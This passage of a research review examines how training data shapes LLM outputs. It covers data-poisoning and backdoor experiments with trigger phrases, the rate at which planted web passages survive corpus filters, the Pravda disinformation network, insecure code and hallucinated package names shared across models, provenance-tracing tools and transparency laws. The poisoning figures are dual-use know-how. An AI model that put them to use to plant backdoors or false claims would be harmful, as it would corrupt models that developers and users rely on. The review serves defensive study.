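*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how much planted text it takes to change a model. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents were meant to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Here, the model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger.

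The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens. This was 0.0035% of the training text for a model with 600 million weights and 0.00016% for the largest model, which was trained on over 20 times as much ordinary text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

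The researchers found the same pattern when they trained an existing model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, the number of planted examples again mattered far more than the amount of ordinary data, even when they increased the ordinary data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

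If the effect depends only on the number of planted documents, the same pages could affect models trained on both small and large corpora. But the figure of 250 documents may not apply to false claims. The trigger phrase was invented, so the planted documents had no competition from ordinary web pages. A false claim about a well-known subject would compete with many accurate pages.

The training runs were also short by current standards. The models trained on about 10 to 40 tokens per weight, while the 7-billion-weight version of Olmo 3 trained on nearly 850. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

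### Getting past the filters

Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, but a page on the web would first have to get through a corpus builder's filters. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often short passages that outsiders add to other people's websites would get through. They inserted the passages into stored copies of Common Crawl pages, so no real site was affected, and then ran the pages through the filters used to build Olmo 3's web corpus.

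| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a place where outsiders can add text | 3.4% |
| Text extraction keeps the passage | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% |
| **All stages** | **0.13%** |

Each percentage in the table applies to what passed the previous stage. Deduplication made no difference, probably because it compares whole documents and a short passage barely changes a long page. The filters also assess whole pages. Pages with the planted passages passed all three filters 5.5% of the time, not much less often than the originals, which contained text that visitors had really written (7.2%).

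By these figures, a bad passage on a page that Common Crawl has captured has roughly a 4% chance (0.719 × 0.055) of surviving extraction and filtering. If two builders used the same tools on the same snapshot, the passage would enter both corpora about 4% of the time. If their tools had the same pass rate but made unrelated choices, it would enter both only about 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04). Real corpora fall somewhere in between. The popular quality classifiers often disagree, which makes any one page less likely to get into every corpus.

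A false claim is much more likely to enter a corpus if many pages repeat it. If the claim is on 100 unrelated pages, and each has a 4% chance of surviving filtering, the chance that a corpus contains none of them is 0.96¹⁰⁰, or under 2%. Differences between filters therefore offer some protection against a single bad page, but very little against a widely copied claim.

Graf and colleagues tested only one set of filters, and other builders process pages differently. Some have a language model rewrite the pages, as NVIDIA did for part of Nemotron-CC. When Graf and colleagues tested rewriting, it removed the signal from crude attacks such as gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims. Some developers may also start to filter less, which would leave more bad pages in the training data. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that models trained on an unfiltered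 pool of web text eventually did better than models trained on filtered versions of it.

Graf and colleagues combine their estimate with Souly's 250-document result to argue that poisoning is feasible. This argument is weaker because Graf's passages averaged only 37.5 words, while Souly's documents averaged 1,680 tokens. 250 of Graf's passages would therefore contain only about 3% as much planted text, and nobody has shown that this is enough.

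### What remains after further training

To measure the effect on models, Graf and colleagues wrote short questions and answers that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus. They mixed these into the pretraining data of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions. The table shows how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted name than to the same statement with the names swapped. A model with no preference would score about 50%.

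| Model | No planted text | 0.001% of tokens planted | 0.1% of tokens planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights, base | 55.3% | 58.3% | 73.9% |
| 65 million weights, fine-tuned | 56.5% | 58.2% | 63.9% |
| 1.3 billion weights, base | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.5% |
| 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.0% |

The planted text clearly changed the base models. Fine-tuning removed much of the effect, especially in the larger model, where a shift of 19 percentage points fell to less than 3. Two chatbots trained on the same planted claim could therefore differ in how much they repeat it, depending on their post-training.

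These models are much smaller than commercial ones, so the trend may not continue. The test also measured probabilities rather than what the models would write in a conversation. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that everything in a shared corpus will show up in every product built on it.

### The Pravda network

The Pravda network may be a real-world attempt to plant claims in many models. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes it as a group of 150 websites that repost material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Few people seem to read the sites. In February 2025, the American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network appeared to be aimed at chatbots, a tactic it calls "LLM grooming".

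In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, published a test of ten chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. According to The Decoder, NewsGuard asked the chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. They repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

UTS (2025), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes a later study that found much less disinformation. Researchers queried ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from two European cities, using 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. The two results aren't directly comparable, because this study used different prompts and fewer chatbots. But the gap suggests that the 33% figure is a poor guide to how often chatbots repeat Russian propaganda in general.

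Neither result shows that the models learned the claims in training. Many chatbots search the web before they answer, and NewsGuard's own report, which Meduza (2025) quotes, says that the network was infiltrating chatbots' "retrieved data". *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes how this can happen through "data voids", topics on which a search finds few legitimate sources. Several chatbots could then repeat the same claim because they found the same page, even if they shared no training data. Blocking the network's sites from search results would prevent this without retraining.

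DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, found pages from the network in Common Crawl, along with pages from Glassbridge, a group of sites that spread pro-Chinese content (*Pravda in the pipeline*, 2026). It also reports signs that language models had learned from such material. This makes it more plausible that these pages reach models through training, but most pages in the raw archive don't survive filtering. Builders who remove exact copies would also keep only one version of an article that the network had posted on dozens of sites, though translations would count as separate documents.

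Researchers could run a better test by turning off web search and asking models about false stories that only the network had published. They could then check whether models trained on those pages repeat the stories more often than similar models trained without them.

Claims from the network could also reach models through more trusted sites. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and the Finnish company CheckFirst reported that Wikipedia articles often cited Pravda sites as sources. If an editor copies a false claim from one into an article, the claim could reach models trained on Wikipedia, even if their developers have blocked every site in the network.

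## Do code models inherit the same insecure habits?

Language models from different companies often write the same kinds of insecure code and sometimes recommend the same nonexistent software packages. They probably learned some of these mistakes from the same public code. But few researchers have checked the training data, and models have also dropped some insecure habits that are common in human code.

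### Where the code comes from

Much of the code in training data comes from GitHub, where programmers store and share their projects. It had over 254 million public projects in April 2025. Another source is Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions, often with short pieces of code that others paste into their own work.

Many developers of code models start with The Stack, a public dataset from the research collaboration BigCode. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), the first version had 3.1 terabytes of code in 358 programming languages. BigCode kept only projects whose licences permit redistribution, then removed exact and near copies. The Stack v2 draws mainly on Software Heritage, an archive of public code, and has about 900 billion tokens in over 600 languages. Programmers can ask BigCode to remove their code from it.

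*The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) and *Common Corpus* (2025) each describe a large collection of openly licensed text that includes code from The Stack. The model in *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) got most of its code from The Stack v2. *daVinci-LLM* (2026) adds a code dataset from NVIDIA to its own collection of GitHub projects, and removes the overlap because both came from GitHub. Code also comes from web pages. Li and colleagues, who compared text extractors, trained a classifier to find pages in Common Crawl that mix code with explanations.

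The builders of these datasets filter by licence, file type, duplication and general quality. An insecure program can pass all these filters because it may still run well. The licence filter is also imprecise. *MixtureVitae* (2025) notes that the first version of The Stack relied on the licence in each project's main folder, which doesn't always cover code copied from elsewhere.

Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, measured how much outdated code gets into training data. They looked up each file from The Stack v2 in an archive that records the history of nearly all public projects, to see whether and why anyone had later changed it. About 17% of the files had a newer version, and 17% of those newer versions fixed a bug, so roughly 3% of all the files had a known bug. Even a cleaned version with 87 million distinct files contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued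 vulnerabilities. This method finds only flaws that someone has fixed and labelled as fixed, so it misses flaws in abandoned code. 58% of the files had never changed after their creation.

### An unsafe file server

The best-documented insecure habit is a flaw called path traversal, in a short program that lets visitors download files from a public folder. The program adds the path in a visitor's request to the folder's location and sends back whatever file it finds there. In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so a visitor who puts enough of them in a request can leave the public folder and read other files on the computer, including ones that contain passwords. A safe program would reject such requests or check that the requested file is inside the public folder.

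*Eradicating the Unseen* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Hamidi, 2025) traced the program to a snippet posted on GitHub in 2010. In 2012, 2014 and 2018, readers warned that it was unsafe, but others replied that it was fine, in one case after testing it, probably with a web browser. Browsers usually remove the dots before sending a request, but an attacker can use software that leaves them in. The snippet also reached Mozilla's developer documentation, several programming courses and a Stack Overflow page with over 758,000 views.

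To find out how far the flaw had spread, the researchers searched GitHub for similar code and found 40,546 candidate projects. A scanning tool flagged 8,397 files as possibly vulnerable. The researchers could run 4,489 of these automatically. In each test, they put a file outside the public folder and tried to download it, which worked for 1,756 projects. The true number is almost certainly higher, because nine of the 30 most popular projects that had failed to start automatically were vulnerable when the researchers ran them by hand.

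They then tested eight chatbots or chatbot modes, including GPT-3.5 and three modes of Microsoft's Copilot. They asked each one ten times for a file server that used no outside libraries, and attacked the programs it wrote.

| Request | Vulnerable programs, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Write a file server | 76 (95%) |
| Now make that file server secure | 42 (52.5%) |
| Write a secure file server (in a new conversation) | 56 (70%) |

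GPT-3.5 and Copilot's "balanced" mode never produced a safe program. Copilot's "precise" mode did best when asked to secure a program it had already written.

These chatbots are now old. The ban on libraries may also have made the flaw more likely, since a good library would include the missing check. The experiment doesn't show that the chatbots learned the flaw from the 2010 snippet or its copies, because programmers who had never seen the snippet could easily forget the same check. Akhoundali and colleagues conclude that the snippet had "likely contaminated" the models, but they did not examine any training data.

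The flaw also turns up in newer models. In *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance*, Rashidi (2026) gave nine open models 31 programming tasks, including serving a file by name from a folder. About five of the 12 programs for that task contained a pattern associated with path traversal. Rashidi searched for the pattern automatically and did not attack the programs, so some may have been safe.

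### The same flaws from different models

In the largest comparison of models, Tihanyi and colleagues used formal verification, which checks a program's behaviour mathematically, on some 331,000 C programs written by nine models. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, reports that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and that the models differed only slightly and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem concludes that models trained on similar data share these errors because the errors follow insecure patterns in that data. The comparison doesn't establish this, because C leaves many safety checks to the programmer, and anyone who writes short C programs without them will make similar errors.

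According to *Broken by Default* (2026), most C code on the internet doesn't check for overflow when calculating how much memory to reserve, and models have learned to leave out the check. A C program often reserves memory for a list by multiplying the number of items by the size of each. If the number is huge, the result can exceed the largest value the computer can store and wrap around to a small one. The program then reserves too little memory and writes past the end of it.

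The same study found that asking for secure code reduced the share of vulnerable programs by only 4 percentage points on average and had no measurable effect on this memory error. Yet when five models reviewed their own flawed programs, they noticed the problem in 70 of 89 cases, so lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. The models may have learned to omit the check from code that lacks it, but the results would also fit a general tendency to write the shortest program that works.

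Asking for secure code sometimes helps much more. *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Kahn and Hastings, 2026) cites an experiment in which a short security instruction reduced vulnerabilities in GPT-4o's code by up to 56%.

Kahn and Hastings also ran their own comparison of ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini. Each assistant wrote three scripts an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from a website, one to send emails from a template, and one to sort files into folders. Anthropic's Claude Code then reviewed the nine scripts and grouped the flaws into 17 types. Nine types appeared in code from all three assistants, and three appeared in code from only one.

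That overlap is weaker evidence than it looks. The reviewer could list at most five flaws per script and listed exactly five every time, so the limit made the products look equally insecure. The same model reviewed every script and may have looked for the same problems in each. Nobody checked its findings by hand. Some flaw types, such as poor error handling, were very broad. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so two of the three products may have shared a model as well as data.

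Models may also have insecure habits of their own. Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software*, had six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus, write web applications. For each model, they made a table of the flaws that tended to accompany visible features such as a login form or a payment page, then used it to predict hidden flaws in other applications by the same model. Even for a category of application left out of the table, at least one prediction was correct in up to 86% of cases.

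Kordonsky and colleagues treat these patterns as a kind of fingerprint. Two models could therefore produce the same types of flaw but in different parts of an application. If so, counting the types they share would overstate how often they fail on the same task.

### Invented package names

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of software, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist. An attacker who notices the invented name can register it and upload malicious software, which anyone who follows the model's advice will install.

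*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often different models invent the same package names. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 each answered about 40,000 programming questions, and between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. They invented 2,282 different names in total, and 104 of these came from all five models.

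Those 104 names are under 5% of the total but account for 2,699 of 6,363 mentions of invented packages, or 42%. One malicious package with the right name could therefore reach users of all four companies' models. However, attackers can't register every name, because four of the 104 are in a section of npm that belongs to one organisation, and PyPI blocks some names.

The figure of 104 comes from the November 2026 version of the study. Earlier versions reported 127, partly because they counted 26 valid Python import names as invented. A package's import name can differ from the name used to install it. The new version also checks every name against the live registries.

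Churilov used the same questions as Spracklen and colleagues, who had tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. The two studies don't show whether comparable models have become more alike, because their figures measure different things and they tested different kinds of models. Spracklen and colleagues found that 81% of the invented names came from only one model, while Churilov counted 104 names that all five newer models invented. Most names in Churilov's study still came from three models or fewer. The earlier group also included many weaker open models, which invented packages much more often and so added many names of their own.

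On average, a pair of the five newer models had 22% of their invented names in common, out of all the names that either had invented. The figure was highest for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, at 34%. The two Claude models, made by the same company, shared only 18%, among the lowest figures. If models from the same developer share more training data, the amount of shared data poorly predicts how many invented names two models have in common.

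Churilov suggests two reasons why models invent the same package names. Tutorials and forum posts may refer to packages by informal names, which several models then learn. Or the models may apply naming conventions too widely and arrive at the same plausible name independently. Churilov could not distinguish between these explanations, and both are consistent with the finding that just over half of the 104 names differ by a single character from a real package.

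The questions may also suggest names. If a question describes a tool without naming it, several models could build a package name from the same words. Questions written by a language model led to more invented packages than questions from Stack Overflow, though this could have other causes.

The models also suggested the names of at least 23 packages that the registries had already removed for containing malware. The models may have learned these names from text written before the removals. But attackers choose names that sound real or resemble those of popular packages, so a model could also have generated them without having seen them.

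Attackers do not seem to have exploited many of the invented names so far. People registered 25 of the 2,282 within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. An AI agent could catch unregistered names by checking the registry before installing anything, but this would miss names that an attacker had already registered.

### Inherited or reinvented?

*Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 114 papers on the quality of code from language models. Ten of them connect insecure training examples with insecure output, but most of this evidence is indirect. Some papers found vulnerable code in training datasets, and others found that models write similar code. One experiment tested the link directly. Researchers planted malicious examples in the training data of a model that designs computer hardware, and the model reproduced them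 when a prompt contained the trigger. Ordinary bad code may have less influence, because the training data also includes good code for the same tasks.

Experiments that improve the training data are more relevant. In one, researchers kept the model design and the amount of training the same but removed code that failed to compile, and the resulting model wrote more correct programs. In another, a small set of manually checked security fixes led to more secure code than an unchecked set about 19 times as large. Removing code with syntax errors had a small effect, reducing the share of invalid programs from 7.13% to 6.68%. These results show that training examples can affect how secure a model's code is, but the experiments did not test whether two models share a flaw because they learned from the same examples.

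Models do not seem to pick up flaws easily from code in a prompt. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, showed six models 200 pieces of real code, in either a vulnerable or a corrected version, and asked them to write something similar. Models that saw the vulnerable version reproduced the flaw only 1.0 to 5.5% more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Around 45% of the programs they wrote were vulnerable, whichever version they saw. The researchers conclude that the flaws come from "entrenched behaviors" that a single example cannot change.

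That conclusion fits with models learning insecure habits in training, but the experiment did not vary the training data. It may also have missed a real difference, because the researchers seem to have used language models to detect the flaws. Language models were not very good at detecting flaws in a separate test in the same paper, and detection errors tend to make two groups look more alike.

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned two models on public comments that contained no code, and the programs the models wrote got worse. Automated checks found 16% more problems in the programs after training on harmless comments and 34% more after training on toxic ones. If several developers fine-tune their models on similar conversations, the models could develop similar weaknesses even if the developers have removed all insecure code from the data.

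Models also don't simply repeat what programmers have posted. Rashidi compared the nine open models with answers from Stack Overflow.

| Practice | Stack Overflow answers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords with a strong hashing method | 17% | 100% |
| Stores passwords with a weak hashing method | 17% | 0% |
| Pastes user input directly into a database query | 12% | 0% |
| Runs user input through the system's command line | 14% | 42% |
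| Writes a secret key for a login service into the code | 0% | 36% |

Some of the human percentages are based on only six or seven answers, but the difference in password storage is large. Popular Stack Overflow answers are often old, and the models seem to have learned from more recent advice. The models did worse when safe code required guarding against a threat that the question didn't mention.

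The mistake with secret keys may have more to do with the length of the answers than with training data. The models wrote complete programs, on average over three times as long as the human answers, and often put a placeholder where the key should go. A short answer that leaves out that part of the program can't contain the mistake. But tutorials also use placeholder keys, so the models could still have learned the habit from public code, even though it did not appear in these Stack Overflow answers.

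## Which records and tools trace a model's output back to its data?

If a developer publishes a model's training data, anyone can search it for documents that contain the same words as an answer. For most commercial models, outsiders have to rely on the developer's description of the data. European law now requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but few summaries show whether two models share any source more specific than Common Crawl.

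### Searching a whole corpus

Reading through trillions of tokens for every search would take far too long, so search tools sort the text in advance. They build a suffix array, which lists every position in the text in the alphabetical order of what follows. For the word "banana", the sorted list is:

a (position 6), ana (4), anana (2), banana (1), na (5), nana (3).

The entries that begin with "an" are next to each other. Here they are the second and third, so "an" occurs twice. To find them, a program checks the middle entry of the list, discards the half that can't contain them, and repeats. With a trillion tokens, this takes about 40 steps.

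In *Infini-gram*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) built suffix arrays for Dolma, RedPajama, C4 and The Pile, which total about 5 trillion tokens. The index takes 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token and 5 for its entry in the suffix array. Counting a phrase in RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made 46 terabytes of text searchable online with *Infini-gram mini*, including DCLM's training set and three Common Crawl snapshots from early 2025. If a model trained on DCLM repeats an odd phrase, a search can show whether the phrase was in that training set. The compressed index needs only 44% as much space as the original text, though searches can take several seconds. They estimate that one machine would need 1,200 days to index the whole Common Crawl archive.

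### Tracing one sentence with OLMoTrace

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses infini-gram to compare a model's answers with its own training data. It works with OLMo models, whose data is public. For the largest of them, it searches 3.2 billion documents from all stages of training. An average answer has 458 tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds to trace.

OLMoTrace starts at each token in an answer and finds the longest run of text from there that also appears in the training data. In one example, the model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace matched the whole phrase when it started at "The". When it started at "space", it found the same phrase without "The", and it dropped this shorter match because the longer one already included it.

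Nearly every answer contains stock phrases that match the training data, so OLMoTrace shows only some of the matches. For each match, it multiplies the relative frequencies of the tokens in the training data, then keeps the matches with the lowest products, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long matches with rare words such as "needle".

The tool then retrieves up to ten documents for each match, choosing at random if there are more. It found ten for the Space Needle phrase. It then merges overlapping matches and ranks the documents with BM25, a standard formula that favours documents that have many words in common with the question and answer, especially rare words. Users can open a document to read the surrounding text and, for most web pages, find the original web address.

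The highest-ranked document is often only loosely related to the conversation. In a test on 98 conversations, GPT-4o rated it relevant 63% of the time.

### Why a match doesn't prove the cause

The ten documents show that the model could have learned the sentence from its training data, but not that it did. OLMoTrace would not match the model's wording to pages that use the event's usual name, the "World's Fair", and there are probably many such pages. If OLMo's developers removed the ten documents and retrained the model, it would probably still give the right year.

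Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matching documents as causes of an answer or as evidence that it is true. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying models, still calls the matches "influential samples". One of its examples is a Chinese sentence about a woman who reads about technology, psychology and history and takes programming classes in her spare time, and the same words appear in the model's post-training data. A match this specific is better evidence of copying than a match on a common fact about a landmark. Testing whether the document caused the answer would still require influence-based attribution or retraining.

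Exact search can also miss the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did better than a rival method on snippets of 7 tokens but much worse on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupts the match. So if a model reproduced an insecure program with different variable names, OLMoTrace might not find the original.

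Searching for similar wording instead of exact matches doesn't solve the problem. *DebugLM* (2026) fine-tuned a Llama model on several datasets and used BM25, which ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to guess which dataset each answer came from. BM25 was right 96% of the time for a set of medical conversations, but only 15% of the time for TruthfulQA and never for a set of questions about hazardous knowledge.

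A model's explanation may also match text in its training data when its conclusion does not. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that when OLMo 2 made moral judgments, the few verbatim matches were mostly in its reasoning rather than its final decision.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, measured how much of a model's behaviour simple counts can explain. Izzo took about 84,000 passages from The Pile, counted which tokens followed each one in the corpus, and compared the counts with the predictions of Pythia models trained on the same corpus. The predictions matched the counts almost exactly for 20% of the passages but differed widely for many others. Larger models trained on the corpus with different random seeds made predictions that were, on average, closer to one another than to the counts. Models with the same data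 and design can therefore agree for reasons that a text search won't reveal.

### Records of how a dataset was made

A search can find a passage in a corpus but can't explain how it got there. For that, someone has to record what the builders did. Several kinds of record exist:

- **Datasheets** are questionnaires that a dataset's creators answer in prose. They cover why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected and processed it, and how they intend people to use it.
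- **Data provenance cards**, from the Data Provenance Initiative, work like a bibliography. A program compiles each dataset's creators, licences, text sources, languages and links. Mahari and colleagues argue that this suits developers who combine hundreds of datasets, because they can simply join the cards together.
- **Croissant** is a machine-readable format from the industry consortium MLCommons. It lists a dataset's version, licence, files and structure, and can include a checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents. It builds on the schema.org vocabulary, which has a field for the works that a dataset derives from.
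- **AI bills of materials** list the components of a whole AI system. In SPDX, a common standard for them, developers can link a model to its training datasets and a component to its ancestors.

The fields most likely to reveal a shared ancestor are those for parent datasets, versions, checksums and teacher models. A source field that contains only "web pages" could describe almost any corpus. A derivative corpus needs more detail, as in these records for two invented corpora:

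| Field | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl snapshots | CC-MAIN-2025-05 and CC-MAIN-2025-08 | CC-MAIN-2025-08 and CC-MAIN-2025-13 |
| Extraction tool | resiliparse | trafilatura |
| Quality classifier | DCLM's original fastText classifier, top 10% | DCLM's original fastText classifier, top 10% |
| Deduplication | MinHash, within each snapshot | MinHash, across both snapshots |

Both builders used snapshot 2025-08, so the corpora could share pages. The shared classifier would also leave the same gaps in both. But a table that one extractor garbles may be intact in the other corpus, and a page that stayed online unchanged could appear twice in Corpus A but only once in Corpus B.

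Developers often publish much less than this. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, cite an analysis in which only 44% of models on Hugging Face had a model card, the basic page describing a model. The lineage graph in *OpenDataArena* is meant to fill such gaps in the documentation of post-training datasets, using papers and web pages.

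### The European template

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data, even if the model is free and open. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what they must include:

| Kind of data | What the developer must disclose |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
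| Smaller public datasets | A general description |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images and so on |
| Other private datasets | Names only if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Pages the developer crawled | The crawler's name and behaviour, the dates, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content |
| Text written by AI models | The names of the models, if they are on the market |

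Developers must also name any existing model they modified, which could reveal that several models started from the same weights. The names of teacher models could likewise reveal which models were distilled from the same teacher.

The template is less useful for finding shared datasets. Developers have to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of all their public data of that type. For a developer with 10 trillion tokens of public text, the threshold would be 300 billion tokens. UltraFeedback and OpenHermes are far smaller, so the developer wouldn't have to name them.

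The template also treats filtered data as part of the original collection. A developer who ran the DCLM classifier on Common Crawl could list only Common Crawl and explain in general terms how they selected pages. Developers give the total amount of text only as a broad range, such as "more than 10 trillion tokens", and don't have to disclose the mix.

The rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before that date. The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026 and can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

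### What developers have published

In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found only four summaries and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4. They found none from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI. By early December, the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, listed 80 summaries on its website *GPAI Training Transparency*. The group believes another 46 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, should have one but don't. It also reports that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

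The group grades each summary from A+ to F on transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether people can find, understand and act on it).

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | A | A+ |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | B+ | A+ |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | B+ | B+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | C+ | D+ |
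| Grok 4.5 | xAI | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek-V4 | DeepSeek | D+ | D+ |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | D | F |

A good grade doesn't always mean readers can learn what is in the data. Bria AI, for example, used only licensed data, about which the template requires very little information.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* lists only one large public dataset, "text from Common Crawl". OpenAI used the same wording for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. These disclosures are better evidence about OpenAI than Hall's impression that the largest developers have moved on from Common Crawl. But OpenAI doesn't say which snapshots it used or how much text it took from them.

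Other developers are vague about different details. xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) names the company's own crawler but describes third-party data only as covering "a diverse set of domains and contexts". Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 has "Not applicable" in the field for earlier models that the developer modified. Microsoft answered one question about Phi-4's data sources by saying that it follows privacy law.

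AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that most developers mentioned well-known datasets such as Common Crawl without specifying the version. None listed the websites they had crawled, although the template asks for them.

If two developers name Common Crawl, a reader can tell that their models learned from the same archive, but not that they share a snapshot, a filter or even one page. Some overlap is likely, because many domains appear in nearly every snapshot. Summaries for open models can be more informative. SpeakLeash, a Polish project, states that its Bielik model is a modified version of a Mistral model, which shows that the two models share weights. Hugging Face received a nearly perfect score for its description of SmolLM3's public datasets. When two developers name the same derivative corpus, a reader can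 tell that their models share it.

### California's AB 2013

Since January 2026, a California law, AB 2013, has required developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. They must disclose the sources or owners of their datasets, roughly how much data there is, and when they collected it. They must also say whether they cleaned the data, whether they used synthetic data, and whether the data includes copyrighted or personal information.

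The collection dates could narrow down which Common Crawl snapshots a developer used, but the law doesn't require developers to identify the snapshots or name the quality classifiers. Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises the law for requiring developers to disclose when they began using each dataset but not to disclose data related to benchmarks. Information about benchmark data could help people find leaked test questions.

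### Trade secrets and lawsuits

Developers argue that detailed disclosure would help their competitors. In December 2025 xAI sued California over AB 2013, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. The European Commission partly accepted this kind of argument when it decided not to require the exact mix of data or details of how developers curate it. The think tank Open Future had proposed that developers disclose the precise size and composition of their datasets, and its *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* argues that the Commission gave up too much.

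The trade-secret argument is stronger for filters and mixtures than for the names of public datasets. A competitor who learned that a model used the October 2026 snapshot would still not know which pages the developer had kept. But the name would let a publisher check whether its articles were in the snapshot, which might help it bring a copyright claim. Mahari and colleagues say developers document their sources less partly because of copyright scrutiny and the work of tracing so many datasets.

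The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used content from a particular website. Disclosure is voluntary, and it would help publishers find their own pages more than it would help researchers compare two models' datasets.

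## Can an outsider tell which datasets a model was trained on?

An outsider can sometimes show that a model was trained on a particular dataset, but can rarely show this for a single document. Most tests require the probability the model assigns to a text. Companies that sell access to closed models often return only the text of an answer, so outsiders usually find weak evidence of what those models were trained on rather than proof.

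| What the outsider can get | What they can test |
|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Whether it learned specially marked test questions, which known corpus its writing resembles, and sometimes whether it derives from another model |
| The probability the model gives to any text | Whether its training data included a document, a collection or a benchmark file |
| The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | How much code, and how much of each language, was in the data used to build the tokenizer |
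| The weights | Which of two related models came first |

### Membership inference

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to test whether a given text was in its training data. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) tried it on simple classifiers, including some built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services, in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*.

Training makes a model better at predicting the text it trains on. The simplest test therefore computes the model's loss on a text x, which is the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. The tester concludes that x was in the training data if

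L(x) < γ,

where γ is a threshold that the tester chooses. The weakness of this test is that some texts are easy to predict anyway. A list of the numbers from 1 to 500 would have a low loss even if no training document contained it.

To help correct for this, the tester also computes the loss on the same text under a reference model that did not train on it, and takes the difference between the two losses. If the loss is 2.6 under the tested model and 2.9 under the reference model, the tested model gives a typical token about 1.35 (e^0.3) times as much probability.

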